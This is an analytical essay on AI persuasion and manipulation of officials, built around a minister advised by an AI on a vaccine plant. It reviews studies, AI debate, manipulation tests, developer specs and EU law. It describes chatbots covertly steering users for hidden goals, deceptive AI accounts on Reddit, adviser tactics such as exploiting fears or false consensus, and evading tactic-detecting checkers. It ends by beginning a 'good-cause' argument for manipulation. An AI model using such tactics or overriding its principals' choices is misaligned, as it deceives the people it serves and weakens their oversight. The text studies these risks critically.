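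The slower models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants also rated these models' arguments as weaker and said they had learned less. This suggests that the AI's advantage came mostly from the amount of information it gave, rather than from reasoning too subtle for a human debater to match. That advantage is therefore not an example of the extreme gap that the argument describes. But developers have since released stronger models, and this experiment doesn't show whether those models would also lose their advantage if they had to write slowly.

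Slowing the AI reduced its persuasiveness to about that of a coached champion, but this doesn't show that people became better at rejecting its false claims. They may just have heard fewer claims, both true and false. To find out, researchers would need to present sound and flawed arguments at different speeds and see whether slower delivery widened the gap between their effects.

Evidence also suggests that brevity alone makes little difference on some subjects. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI models argued people out of conspiracy theories. Telling the models to be concise roughly halved the length of their replies without detectably weakening their effect, while telling them to avoid facts and counterarguments weakened it sharply. One possible reason is that a few good facts are enough to damage a conspiracy theory, while the merits of a government policy depend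 on many. However, the experiment didn't limit the models to a human typing speed.

If fast, dense messages worked by preventing people from thinking, we might expect the resulting opinions to fade unusually quickly. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4 (too small to detect). The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is mild evidence that people had thought about its arguments as much as about the humans'.

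Slowing an adviser may help most by giving the minister time to argue back, but she also has to want to argue. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to AI argued less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to people seeing little point in arguing with something whose opinion they can't change. An adviser that visibly revised its recommendation when the minister found a mistake might encourage her to look for more.

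The right pace depends on how fast her office can check claims. If an official needs 20 minutes per claim, 12 claims take four hours and 37 take more than twelve. An adviser should match its pace to that, but this only helps with claims that her officials can check at all. Some claims will be beyond them however long they have, just as a beginner who plays chess by post against a grandmaster loses despite having days to think about each move.

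### The laboratory and the world

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) found almost no sign of AI persuasion in the US midterm elections of November 2026, though we might expect to see results by now if AI systems persuade better than champions. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of the spending, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. When one campaign sent voters text messages from a chatbot, only 1.7% replied. Foreign influence operations have done no better. The five described in OpenAI's first report on the subject all scored 2 or lower on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

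The election result is less informative than the chatbot figure, because advertisements aren't conversations and polls can miss by four points for many reasons. The Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. The 1.7% figure shows that most people won't talk to a campaign's chatbot. The need to get people's attention also limits how much money AI can save campaigns. Simon cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, persuading a voter costs $48 to $75 with a chatbot and $100 by traditional means.

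Linch likewise thinks that AI's persuasive ability in the world, broadly understood, is between that of an average person and an average professional. But he reports that researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their opinions, and the accounts reached the 98th percentile of users for persuasiveness. Some of the accounts used invented identities, such as a rape victim, so the result doesn't show how well honest argument would have worked. It does suggest that AI can be very persuasive outside the laboratory when people have asked to hear arguments.

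The participants in the Hackenburg experiments were paid volunteers from an online panel, talking to strangers about policies they had no power over. Most of the ways a minister differs from them make her harder to persuade. She has officials, political opponents and several days to decide, and she will have to defend the decision in public. She probably also knows more about health policy, though this may help only a little. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Few members of an online panel know as much as a specialist, so this comparison may understate the value of expertise.

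The decision-maker is more exposed because the adviser already has her attention, which the campaign chatbots failed to get. And if she has to sign on Friday, it doesn't help her much that most of the AI's effect disappears within ten months.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, argues that AI could soon exceed the best human persuaders. He imagines something like a much better politician than Bill Clinton, which wouldn't need anything like hypnosis. In one of his examples, a persuader convinces each of several generals that all the others support a coup. The claim may be false when the first general hears it and true by the time the last one does. An adviser could similarly win a cabinet vote for the plant by telling each minister that the rest had already agreed. Its record would look perfect afterwards because its claim would have come true.

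### Rival advisers

If the minister can't find the flaw in an argument, another AI system might find it for her. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate, in which two systems argue for opposite answers and a human or a weaker system decides which is right. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge wouldn't need to be as clever as the debaters.

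Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with little-known facts about science and technology, such as American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three statements of up to 100 words. The judges weren't experts, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The share of judges who chose the correct answer rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. Other judges questioned a single AI adviser that argued for either the right or the wrong answer, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 51.3% to 48.8%.

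The gain is encouraging but modest. Guessing would have been right half the time, and more than 40% of the judges were still wrong after the debate. Part of the gain may reflect the low starting point, and with roughly a hundred people in each group, chance could explain the difference between the two final figures. Judges did better when small groups voted after reading a debate, with confident members' votes counting for more. These groups were right 65.3% of the time. Having judges discuss the debate before the final answer did not improve accuracy. A minister might therefore benefit from collecting her officials' written opinions before they meet.

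She couldn't safely leave the judging to a cheaper AI system. Debate improved the accuracy of some AI judges but not most of them. Carro and colleagues found that when a panel consisted of copies of one model, its judges tended to follow the majority, and those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. On panels of different models, judges in the minority gave up wrong answers more often.

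Earlier results are mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that human judges helped by debate were right about disputed Covid-19 claims 70.1% of the time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people shown opposing AI arguments did no better overall than people who just consulted a model. According to Carro and colleagues' review of the field, debate has worked best when the debaters could read a source that the judge couldn't see. The minister's situation is fairly similar, since her advisers would have read a literature that she has no time to read.

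The format of a debate can distort the result too. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), judges tended to favour whichever AI debater spoke second when the two took turns, so it is better for both to submit their statements at the same time. Giving each side equal space can make a one-sided question look balanced, as it can in a briefing.

Debate also doesn't remove the capability gap. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger AI system. For a given difference in ability, overseers succeeded most often with debate, but their success fell in every contest as the AI system became stronger. A rival debater can also expose only the errors it notices. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an online forum post, warns that AI systems may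 be unable to catch each other's lies even if they aren't colluding. Two copies of one model would also share many mistakes, so a false assumption that both accepted might never come up.

A rival might therefore be most useful if its job is to find things for the minister's officials to check, rather than to persuade her. A random check would probably miss a single wrong figure, but a rival that has read the whole briefing can point to it. The officials then only have to verify that figure, not decide which system argues better. To limit false alarms, the minister could allow the rival at most three challenges per briefing and record how many turn out to be justified.

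Sometimes the two systems will give the same figures but different answers on whether a 5% chance of an epidemic justifies spending 400 million. The officials then have nothing left to check, and the minister has to make that judgment herself.

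## Tests and rules for drawing the line

An official who has checked every figure in a briefing still can't say whether the adviser influenced the minister in a legitimate way. The minister needs an answer by Friday, and philosophers won't have agreed on an account of manipulation by then. Four shorter tests may help:

- *Disclosure:* would the influence still work if the adviser explained what it was doing and why?
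- *Endorsement:* would she approve of it afterwards?
- *False conclusion:* would it have worked as well if the conclusion had been false?
- *Sincerity:* does the adviser accept the reasons it gives and share the emotions it appeals to?

### Would it survive disclosure?

Suppose the adviser told the health minister, "I keep mentioning public inquiries because I have noticed that they frighten you." The reminders would lose most of their effect, and she might stop using the adviser. A selective briefing would also fail if the adviser mentioned the six unfavourable studies it had left out. A complete briefing would be no less persuasive if the adviser explained how it had put the briefing together.

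The disclosure test is too lenient on influence that is already open. An adviser that plans to nag the minister all week can tell her so in advance, and this may even make the nagging more effective, because she then knows how much of it to expect. Framing can also still work after it is disclosed, because knowing about it only partly protects people.

The test is also too strict on ordinary tact. If the adviser finds a serious mistake in a speech the minister has written, it might first praise the passages that really are good, so that she will take the criticism calmly. The praise would sound hollow if the adviser announced this purpose, so it fails the test. But few people would call it manipulation, because it is honest and helps her think about the mistake. We could ask instead whether she would *object* on learning what the adviser had done. She probably wouldn't, but we would then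 be testing for her approval rather than for whether the influence works in the open.

### When investors knew about the bank's interest

The disclosure test assumes that people discount an influence once they know about it. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, tested a version of this assumption at the University of Bayreuth. They had 2,300 people invest in an imaginary index fund over six periods, using play money they could later exchange for real money. Each person first decided how much of 100 units to invest per period, then picked one of two providers.

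One provider charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value. The other charged 6 units and took 3%. Before any growth, someone who invests 50 units keeps (50 − 2) × 0.91 = 43.7 with the first provider and (50 − 6) × 0.97 = 42.7 with the second. For someone who invests 100, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Both funds follow the same index, so growth multiplies both figures by the same factor. The first provider is therefore better for anyone who invests up to 66 units, and the second for anyone who invests more, whatever the market does.

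Some investors could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and instructed to promote a randomly chosen provider. When the researchers simply asked the model which provider was better, it was right 99% of the time. They presented the chatbot to one group as a neutral AI adviser. They told another group that it belonged to their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would receive a bonus depending on the investor's choice. Other investors consulted people who earned a commission for steering them to a particular provider.

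Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. With advice, the shares were as follows:

| Adviser | When promoting the better provider | When promoting the worse provider |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| People without special training | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional financial advisers | 82.2% | 38.4% |

The neutral chatbot raised the share of best choices by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better provider and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors about the bank's interest did not detectably weaken the chatbot's influence. When it promoted the worse provider, investors who knew of the interest did 0.8 points better than those who didn't, but the margin of error was about 8 points, so disclosure could still have a modest protective effect.

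The disclosure was also rather vague. Investors knew that the bank might gain from their choice, but not which choice would earn it the bonus, so they couldn't tell whether the chatbot's recommendation served the bank or them. A more explicit warning might have worked better, but Greubel and colleagues cite another experiment on chatbots that promote sponsored products, in which explicit disclosure of the sponsorship didn't significantly reduce the chatbots' influence.

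One likely reason is that a warning gives people grounds for suspicion but doesn't tell them which provider is better. They still have to do the sum. Being good at the task gave limited protection. Among investors for whom the second provider was better, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, but only 48.4% did so after the neutral chatbot had argued for the other one. (Some of them may have got it right by simply picking the lower percentage fee, which would have left them with little to say against a fluent argument.)

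Disclosure is therefore a weak safeguard unless it leads people to check the advice. If the minister learns that her adviser's supplier hopes to build the vaccine plant, she has good reason to get a second opinion, but she may be no safer than the bank's customers if she only reads the notice and carries on.

Financial regulators already require more than disclosure. Greubel and colleagues note that European investment firms must act in their clients' best interests and consider equivalent products, and that American brokers can't satisfy their duty of care by disclosure alone. They propose that firms also screen for recommendations that are worse than an available alternative in every possible outcome. A government could ask its advisers to do the same, for example by rejecting a plant design if another would deliver the same doses just as quickly for less money. But most decisions that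 reach a minister involve real trade-offs, and the screen would not catch bad recommendations in those cases.

### Would she endorse it afterwards?

Under the endorsement test, the minister looks back, knowing how the adviser influenced her, and judges whether she approves. She may well be glad if it showed her typical photographs of an outbreak, because they helped her understand a number, but she will probably be furious if it exploited her fear of scandal. Tact usually passes the test, as it should, since most people don't mind discovering that someone took care over how to criticise them.

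But the persuasion itself may have produced the endorsement. Suppose the adviser frightens the minister so badly that she can think of little except epidemics. She approves the plant, and a month later an official explains what the adviser did. She replies that it was right to frighten her because so many lives are at stake. Her fear led her to approve both the plant and the way she was persuaded. In an extreme case, Beth, the brainwashed professor, might sincerely thank the dean because her new values make hard work seem more important than anything he did to her.

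It seems better to ask the minister after the fear has faded, or to ask a colleague who has the same responsibilities but hasn't talked to the adviser, than to consider what the minister would have said beforehand. Relying on her earlier view would penalise honest persuasion that changes someone's standards. For example, a minister who distrusts all statistics might object in advance to any briefing that relied on them, and later learn from examples she had checked herself that her distrust was excessive.

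Whether the minister later endorses the briefing also depends on luck. If the chance of an epidemic is 5%, there is a 95% chance that the plant will never be needed. She may then resent even a flawless briefing, whereas she may forgive a manipulative one if the epidemic comes.

The Bayreuth investors rated their satisfaction with the advice from 1 to 5. Those who used the neutral chatbot gave an average rating of 4.08 when it had promoted the better provider and 3.75 when it had promoted the worse one. Greubel and colleagues suggest that unusually low ratings could trigger an audit, which is reasonable as long as nobody treats high ratings as proof that the advice was sound. The investors did not know that the chatbot had misled them, so their ratings were not informed endorsements. The same is usually true of a minister who says she is happy with her adviser, because she doesn't know whether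 the adviser has misled her.

### Would it work as well for a false conclusion?

The false-conclusion test relies on an experiment instead of the target's opinion. A developer could have the adviser promote a worthless plant to a group of officials and see whether the same method still wins their approval. Playing on their fears would probably work about as well as before, but a complete briefing would work much less well because it would include the evidence against the plant. The test applies the idea that legitimate influence tracks reasons.

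The Bayreuth chatbot did badly on this test because it was only slightly more persuasive when it promoted the better provider than when it promoted the worse one. Compared with no advice, its promotion multiplied the odds that an investor would choose the promoted provider by about 3.9 when that provider was the better one and by about 3.3 when it was the worse one.

The test also rules out some honest influence. Suppose a stranger truthfully tells a driver that the bridge ahead is closed, and she turns round. She would have done the same if he had been lying, so his warning fails the test, even though he has only informed her. Trust in doctors works in the same way, and so might a careful argument from an AI system that is far more capable than the person it advises.

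We can avoid this result by asking whether the persuader would have *used* the method for a false conclusion, rather than whether it would have worked. The honest stranger wouldn't have mentioned the bridge if it had been open. But this question would also excuse an adviser that frightens ministers only into good decisions. A developer should therefore ask both questions. If a method works equally well for false conclusions, that is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove manipulation.

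Some manipulation passes the original test. Suppose the minister gives in to nagging only when she already suspects that the adviser is right, and always holds out against worthless projects. The nagging then works much better for true conclusions than for false ones, but it is still manipulation, because she signs to make it stop.

### Does the adviser mean it?

The political scientist Keith Dowding judges the persuader rather than the target, by whether the persuader accepts the reasons he offers and shares the emotions he appeals to. This test plausibly counts as manipulation both Jones's quoting of Scripture he doesn't believe and the lobbyist's talk of jobs he privately thinks irrelevant. It also allows a doctor who is alarmed by a patient's smoking to show her alarm.

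Fanatics pass this test easily because they share the terror they spread, while some considerate people fail it. Suppose a Catholic wonders whether her faith allows her to donate a kidney, and an atheist friend shows her that the Church approves of organ donation. He fails the test because he gives the Church's teaching no weight himself, but he has told her something true that matters to her. An adviser that thinks the minister's promise not to borrow is foolish can also tell her that the plant would require no borrowing. Jones differs from both because he pretends to share his listeners' faith. The test works better if it forbids only this kind of pretence.

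The requirement that an adviser share the emotions it appeals to is harder to apply to an AI, since people disagree about whether AI systems have emotions. If they have none, a strict version would forbid the adviser to show the minister even a typical photograph of a ward. A workable substitute is to check whether the adviser gives the danger the same weight in its own recommendation as in its appeal to her. Officials could tell a copy of the adviser that the disease has turned out to be mild. If the copy recommends the plant as strongly as before, the adviser was using the danger to persuade her while basing its recommendation on something else.

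### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, says they should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations, good arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It defines manipulation as influencing people by illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency", and also forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases.

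On its own, the phrase about bypassing would be too lenient, because a frightened minister still deliberates. The clause about weaknesses is much stricter and closer to Rudinow's account, and it would cover both the reminders about inquiries and the anchoring trick with the 900 million plant. A separate rule against deception covers selective emphasis and technically true but misleading statements, so Claude shouldn't show the minister three favourable studies as if they were the whole literature. The document draws on several accounts of manipulation, and one clause may cover a tactic that another misses.

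The word "relevant" leaves some hard cases open, such as telling the minister that the plant would help her party hold a marginal seat. For an official, it seems best to take the word to mean relevant to the decision her office requires her to make.

Askell and colleagues also call it a "red flag for manipulation" if Claude wouldn't feel comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence her, or expects that she would be upset to find out. This heuristic combines the disclosure and endorsement tests and, like them, misses open nagging, because the target already knows about it. (Nagging does seem to break the wider rule, since repeating a request is neither evidence nor argument.) The heuristic also relies on the model's sense of what it would be comfortable sharing, so it protects people least when training has gone wrong.

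Claude's constitution acknowledges that distinguishing manipulation from influence that respects someone's reason "can get ethically complicated", and expects such questions to become more relevant as AI systems gain larger epistemic advantages over people. It does not say that the line itself will get harder to draw, although the capability-gap argument suggests that it will. Anthropic's answer is to rely mainly on Claude's judgment and its understanding of human ethics, which is probably wise for cases nobody has foreseen. But as the constitution notes elsewhere, clear rules make violations easier to identify, and without them a minister's officials would find it harder to hold an AI adviser to account.

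OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it has reorganised the guidance around five values. One of these is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. An adviser that exploits the minister's fears clearly violates this value, but the value alone doesn't settle whether an adviser that chooses a vivid photograph does too.

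Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so neither the model nor the reader learns from them how to handle difficult cases. This matters for manipulation because hardly anyone needs a rule to know that obvious cases, such as brainwashing, are wrong.

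The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives more detail about steering users. OpenAI promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. By default, a model also must not covertly pursue goals that affect its answers "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". When OpenAI announced an earlier version, it said that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda" and should help people make their own best decisions.

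These rules mostly treat manipulation as the pursuit of a hidden aim. They cover the chatbots that secretly promoted harmful options to their users, but offer less guidance on an adviser that openly wears someone down. In the 2025 version, the "relevant authority" may be the developer, the company that builds a product on OpenAI's model. In one example, OpenAI lets a developer instruct the model to argue against affirmative action and accepts that the user may not know this.

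Suppose a company that hopes to build the vaccine plant also supplies the minister's adviser. Under the 2025 wording, the company's consent might be enough to permit an aim the minister doesn't know about. She would then have to rely on OpenAI's general promise about manipulation and on its separate usage policies, which forbid some kinds of intentional deception. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI added a section called "No other objectives" in September 2025. That section restricts goals a model might adopt on its own, but the aim here comes from the developer.

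A published rule also doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it. *SpecEval* (2025), a paper on how well models follow such rules, reports that an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o sycophantic (too ready to flatter and agree with users), although the company's Model Spec explicitly discouraged this.

### European law and a right not to be manipulated

Article 5 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans manipulative AI systems only when several conditions hold together:

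- the system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones
- the aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision
- she makes a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made
- this causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to

Suppose the adviser plays on the minister's fears until she approves the plant. This plausibly meets every condition of the ban except harm. If the plant is worth building, it is hard to say who suffers significant harm, so the ban may not apply. If the plant is useless, the public loses 400 million, and lawyers could argue about whether a loss spread over a whole country is significant. If the adviser instead frightened her into refusing a good plant, people might die for lack of vaccine. But the chance of an epidemic is 5%, so it would be hard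 to call those deaths reasonably likely in advance.

Article 5 separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, a list that does not include a minister's fear of scandal.

The law is closest to Hanna's account, which holds that manipulation makes the target's deliberation worse, but the law also requires harm. In guidelines published in 2025, the European Commission contrasts manipulation with lawful persuasion, which is open and respects a person's autonomy. The Commission also recognizes that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it. This matters for an AI adviser whose developer rewarded it only for winning agreement.

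Article 50 of the Act also generally requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system. Greubel and colleagues note that people don't learn from this whose interests the system serves. The minister already knows that her adviser is a machine, so she would learn nothing from the notice.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein goes further in his 2025 book *Manipulation*, where he proposes a right not to be manipulated. He treats manipulation as a kind of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. In earlier work he warned that a general legal ban could be vague and too broad, and suggested that lawmakers start with particular practices. He compared the worst of these to theft, because they take people's money without their real consent.

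Such a right has an important advantage over Article 5. If the minister has a right not to be manipulated, the adviser wrongs her by playing on her fears even when the plant turns out to be a good investment. But the trickery account doesn't fit open nagging well, and starting with practices that resemble theft would mostly protect consumers. It is also unclear who should hold the right when an official decides for others. A minister who told her adviser to frighten her whenever necessary would be waiving a safeguard that the public also relies on, whereas a shopper can waive protection that is only her own.

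### Counting tactics separately from changed minds

Enforcing any of these rules requires detecting manipulation. Honest arguments change minds too, so measuring how often people change their minds isn't enough. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper, therefore separately measures the frequency of manipulative tactics ("propensity") and the effect on people's beliefs and actions ("efficacy").

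The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants gave their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 at the start and again at the end. In between, two groups discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative tactics in pursuit of a hidden goal. For the other, they gave it the hidden goal but told it not to deceive people or make things up. A third group read cards that favoured one side instead of talking to the model.

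The researchers also tested whether people would act on their opinions. In the policy experiments, for instance, participants could sign a petition or donate part of their bonus to a non-profit the researchers had invented.

To measure propensity, they had another AI model search each reply in the policy conversations for eight tactics:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning other groups
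- making someone doubt her surroundings
- making her doubt her own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

At least one of these appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal.

The AI did not reliably change more minds when it used more tactics. On public policy, both versions of the AI did better than the cards on three of the four measures, with no significant difference between the two versions. On investments, the openly manipulative instructions helped on only one measure. On health, those instructions made people more likely to reverse their opinion. The version with only a hidden goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing opinions on health.

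Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with smaller effects, and maligning other groups with larger ones. These correlations don't show that fear is a poor tactic, because the model may have used it when people were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct the correlations for multiple comparisons.

Separating tactics from effects is useful because a developer can count tactics before releasing a model, and because an attempt at manipulation matters even if it fails. But the count depends on which tactics are listed, and the eight here don't include choosing one-sided evidence, although both versions of the model had instructions to argue for one side. The same paper describes rational persuasion as having transparent goals. By that standard, a model with a hidden goal wasn't engaged in rational persuasion even in the 91.2% of replies where the checker found none of the eight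 tactics. A checker may also struggle to tell an appropriate appeal to fear, such as a typical photograph of a ward, from an exaggerated one.

The efficacy figures don't separate the effect of arguments from the effect of tactics, because each conversation mixed the two. The researchers therefore call the measure "persuasive" rather than "manipulative" efficacy.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to a minister. The researchers tested one model, only in text, on people who had little at stake. Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the findings may not hold for other groups, including people who run governments. Because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical, no test like this can show directly that a system meets the harm condition in Article 5.

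### Labelling tactics as they appear

A checker like the one at Google DeepMind could also help the minister herself by adding labels such as "appeal to guilt" or "false urgency" to the adviser's messages as they arrived. The labels would be more specific than a notice about the supplier's interests, because they would mark the sentences she should be careful with. Most existing tools are made for developers instead. DarkBench, for example, tests models for sycophancy and for tricks that keep users talking, but users don't see the results during a conversation.

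Labels would need to be very accurate. Suppose a checker catches 80% of the replies that contain a tactic and wrongly labels 10% of those that don't (both figures are invented). If 8.8% of replies contain a tactic, then out of 1,000 replies it would correctly label about 70 and wrongly label about 91. More than half of its warnings would be false alarms, and a busy minister would soon stop reading them.

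An accurate label for a type of argument may not show that the argument is misleading. Greubel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to label the types of argument in their transcripts, and two people who also labelled a sample agreed with the model 90% of the time. The chatbots talked about fees in 90.8% of their conversations, so they must have done so in at least four-fifths of the conversations where they promoted the worse provider. The label "argument about fees" would have been correct each time, but it would not have warned anyone, because the fault lay in how the chatbot compared the fees.

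A developer could also make the labels unreliable by training the adviser against them. If the developer rewarded the adviser for winning agreement and penalised it for each label, training would favour tactics the checker overlooked, such as leaving out studies. It would be safer for the minister's office to choose its own checker and deny the company that trains the adviser access to it.

The most useful labels would probably supply the information missing from the advice. If an AI adviser shows a decision-maker a photograph of a disfigured child, the label "appeal to fear" is accurate, but she still doesn't know how afraid to be. She could judge that from the label "This complication affects one patient in 50,000", which her officials can check.

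## Whether a good cause can justify manipulating an official

Suppose a minister has read an honest briefing, checked what she can, and still refuses to build a vaccine plant. Her AI adviser thinks people may die as a result, and it knows that reminding her of public inquiries would change her mind. Whether it may do so depends partly on what makes manipulation wrong, because a good cause might remove one kind of wrong but not another.

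### Harm

Manipulation often harms its target, which is the most obvious explanation of why it is wrong, but it can seem wrong even when the target benefits. Suppose a man refuses to see a doctor, and his son plays on his terror of dying alone until he goes. The doctor finds a cancer early enough to cure it. The father is much better off, yet he has a fair complaint about how his son got him there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says that few people, if any, defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms the target. It is more plausible that harm makes manipulation worse.

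Cass Sunstein's chapter *Evaluating Manipulation* (2025) objects to manipulation on welfare grounds, because it lets outsiders who lack critical information choose for people whose own lives are at stake and who probably know more about those lives. This is a good reason not to manipulate a car buyer, who knows better than the salesman what she can afford. It is a much weaker reason not to manipulate a minister, because her adviser may know far more than she does about epidemics, and the lives at stake are mostly not hers. If welfare were all that mattered, an adviser that knew better would have a strong case for manipulating her. Sunstein also argues that manipulation insults a person's dignity and deprives her of agency, and this objection doesn't depend on who is better informed.

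### Autonomy

Autonomy is, roughly, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment. Noggle explains how manipulation threatens it using Robert Goodin's term "putative will", which means what someone would have chosen without the manipulation. Manipulation changes that choice without making it fit her aims any better. Rational persuasion can also change it, but by showing her facts or helping her examine her aims, so the new choice serves them better.

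In an example from the Stanford entry, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. He helped her carry out her own decision, but it would have been better to do so honestly. One could explain both judgments by saying that he undermined her autonomy briefly to protect it in the long run. This explanation assumes that we may trade some of a person's autonomy now for more of it later, which many people would deny.

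The philosopher Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that autonomy has little to do with whether manipulation is wrong. She says a manipulator doesn't take away the target's choice and usually depends on the target making one. Buss also denies that an autonomous person would reject all manipulation, since much of it is harmless or even valuable. Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate through manipulation.

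Defenders of autonomy can reply that someone who acts on a false belief has still chosen, but is less able to achieve her own ends, which can reasonably count as a loss of autonomy. They can also reply that the manipulation lovers would accept may not be wrongful. The first reply fits the minister well. She signs the approval herself, but she is trying to spend public money wisely, and an exaggerated fear makes her worse at it. Buss's point about love doesn't help the adviser much, because a briefing doesn't need an air of mystery.

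### Using someone's judgment as a tool

Claudia Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", choosing whichever ones move people. This suggests a link with Immanuel Kant's principle that we must not treat people merely as means. But Kant's idea of a rational agent seems so intellectual that a strict Kantian might condemn every appeal to emotion.

Massimo Renzo's view avoids this problem. He holds that manipulators use a person's ability to reason rather than disabling it, and that the wrong lies in turning that ability against her to serve the manipulator's ends. The adviser, for instance, doesn't forge the minister's signature but relies on her to think about the risk of an inquiry and conclude that approval is safer.

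Manipulation for the target's own good is the difficult case for this view, because it serves her ends as well as the manipulator's. Renzo replies that the manipulator still imposes an end of his own, that she achieve her goal, when she was entitled to choose whether and how to pursue it. This explains the father's complaint. The father and son both wanted the father to be healthy, but he had the right to decide how much risk to take. For the same reason, the adviser can't excuse itself by saying that the minister also wants fewer people to die.

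### Is the wrong always the breach of another right?

Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that manipulation isn't wrong in itself, but only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She points to cases that seem innocent even though they make someone reason worse. For example, a saleswoman shows a customer suits before ties so that the ties will seem cheap, and a basketball player taunts an opponent for playing safe until the opponent makes risky, bad plays.

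Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, replies that people who join a competition give up claims they would otherwise have. Boxers, for example, may knock each other out, even though knocking people out is wrong by default. This reply is convincing for basketball but less so for the customer, who may not realise he is in a contest.

The hardest case for Gibert concerns Molly and Sue, two friends who are both attracted to Tom. Molly truthfully tells Tom, who isn't tall, that Sue has only dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. This seems wrong, but it is hard to say which of Tom's other rights Molly has infringed. Gibert suggests a right not to be misled. Parmer calls this ad hoc because Gibert has no general theory of such rights, and he doubts that any theory could forbid misleading people while permitting manipulation.

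Parmer seems to have the better argument, but the adviser's case for manipulating the minister would be little stronger if he were wrong. On Gibert's view, manipulating her may still violate her right to make the decision, and perhaps the public's right to have her make it. The adviser also can't defend the manipulation by appealing to the rules of a contest, because its job is to help her.

### What public office changes

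Frightening the minister into approving the plant might help her career, so Barnhill's definition of manipulation, which refers to the target's self-interest, fits her case badly. She can still complain that the adviser took over a decision that was hers to make.

*The Ethics of Persuasion* (Galley 2026) discusses the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's argument that paternalism isn't always about someone's welfare. In her example, a man begins to ask a question at a talk, and a colleague who thinks she can put it better interrupts and asks it for him. The colleague has intruded on something that was under his control, though she isn't protecting his interests.

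Unlike the man, who faces a question of his own, the minister holds her power for the public, so an adviser that takes it over also wrongs the people who gave it to her. Noggle observes that manipulation seems to undermine the consent on which democratic legitimacy depends. Voters can remove a minister who decides badly, but if her adviser is really making the decisions, they may remove her and leave the adviser in place to steer her successor.

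The minister also has to give the real reasons for her decision. Suppose she approves the plant because she is afraid of scandal. If parliament asks why, she can cite the risk of epidemics, which isn't why she approved it, or admit her fear, which doesn't justify spending 400 million. If she doesn't realize she acted out of fear, she will sincerely give the wrong reason. Parliament might then spend weeks examining the epidemic forecast without learning why she approved the plant. If the forecast later improves, she may not reconsider, because her approval never depended on it.

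People can sometimes make manipulation acceptable by consenting to it. A man who wants to exercise more might ask a friend to trick him into going running. It is unclear whether a minister can give the same kind of consent when she is using power she holds on behalf of others. If she tells an AI adviser to frighten her whenever she is about to make a mistake, she is letting it decide what counts as a mistake.

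A private agreement to be manipulated would differ from the delegation that ministers do all the time. When a minister delegates properly, other people can find out who decided and hold someone responsible. Under a private agreement, decisions that were partly the adviser's would be attributed to the minister.

### The good-cause argument

The best case for manipulating her goes as follows:

1. The adviser knows that building the plant is the better choice.
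2. It has given the minister its reasons, and they have failed to persuade her.
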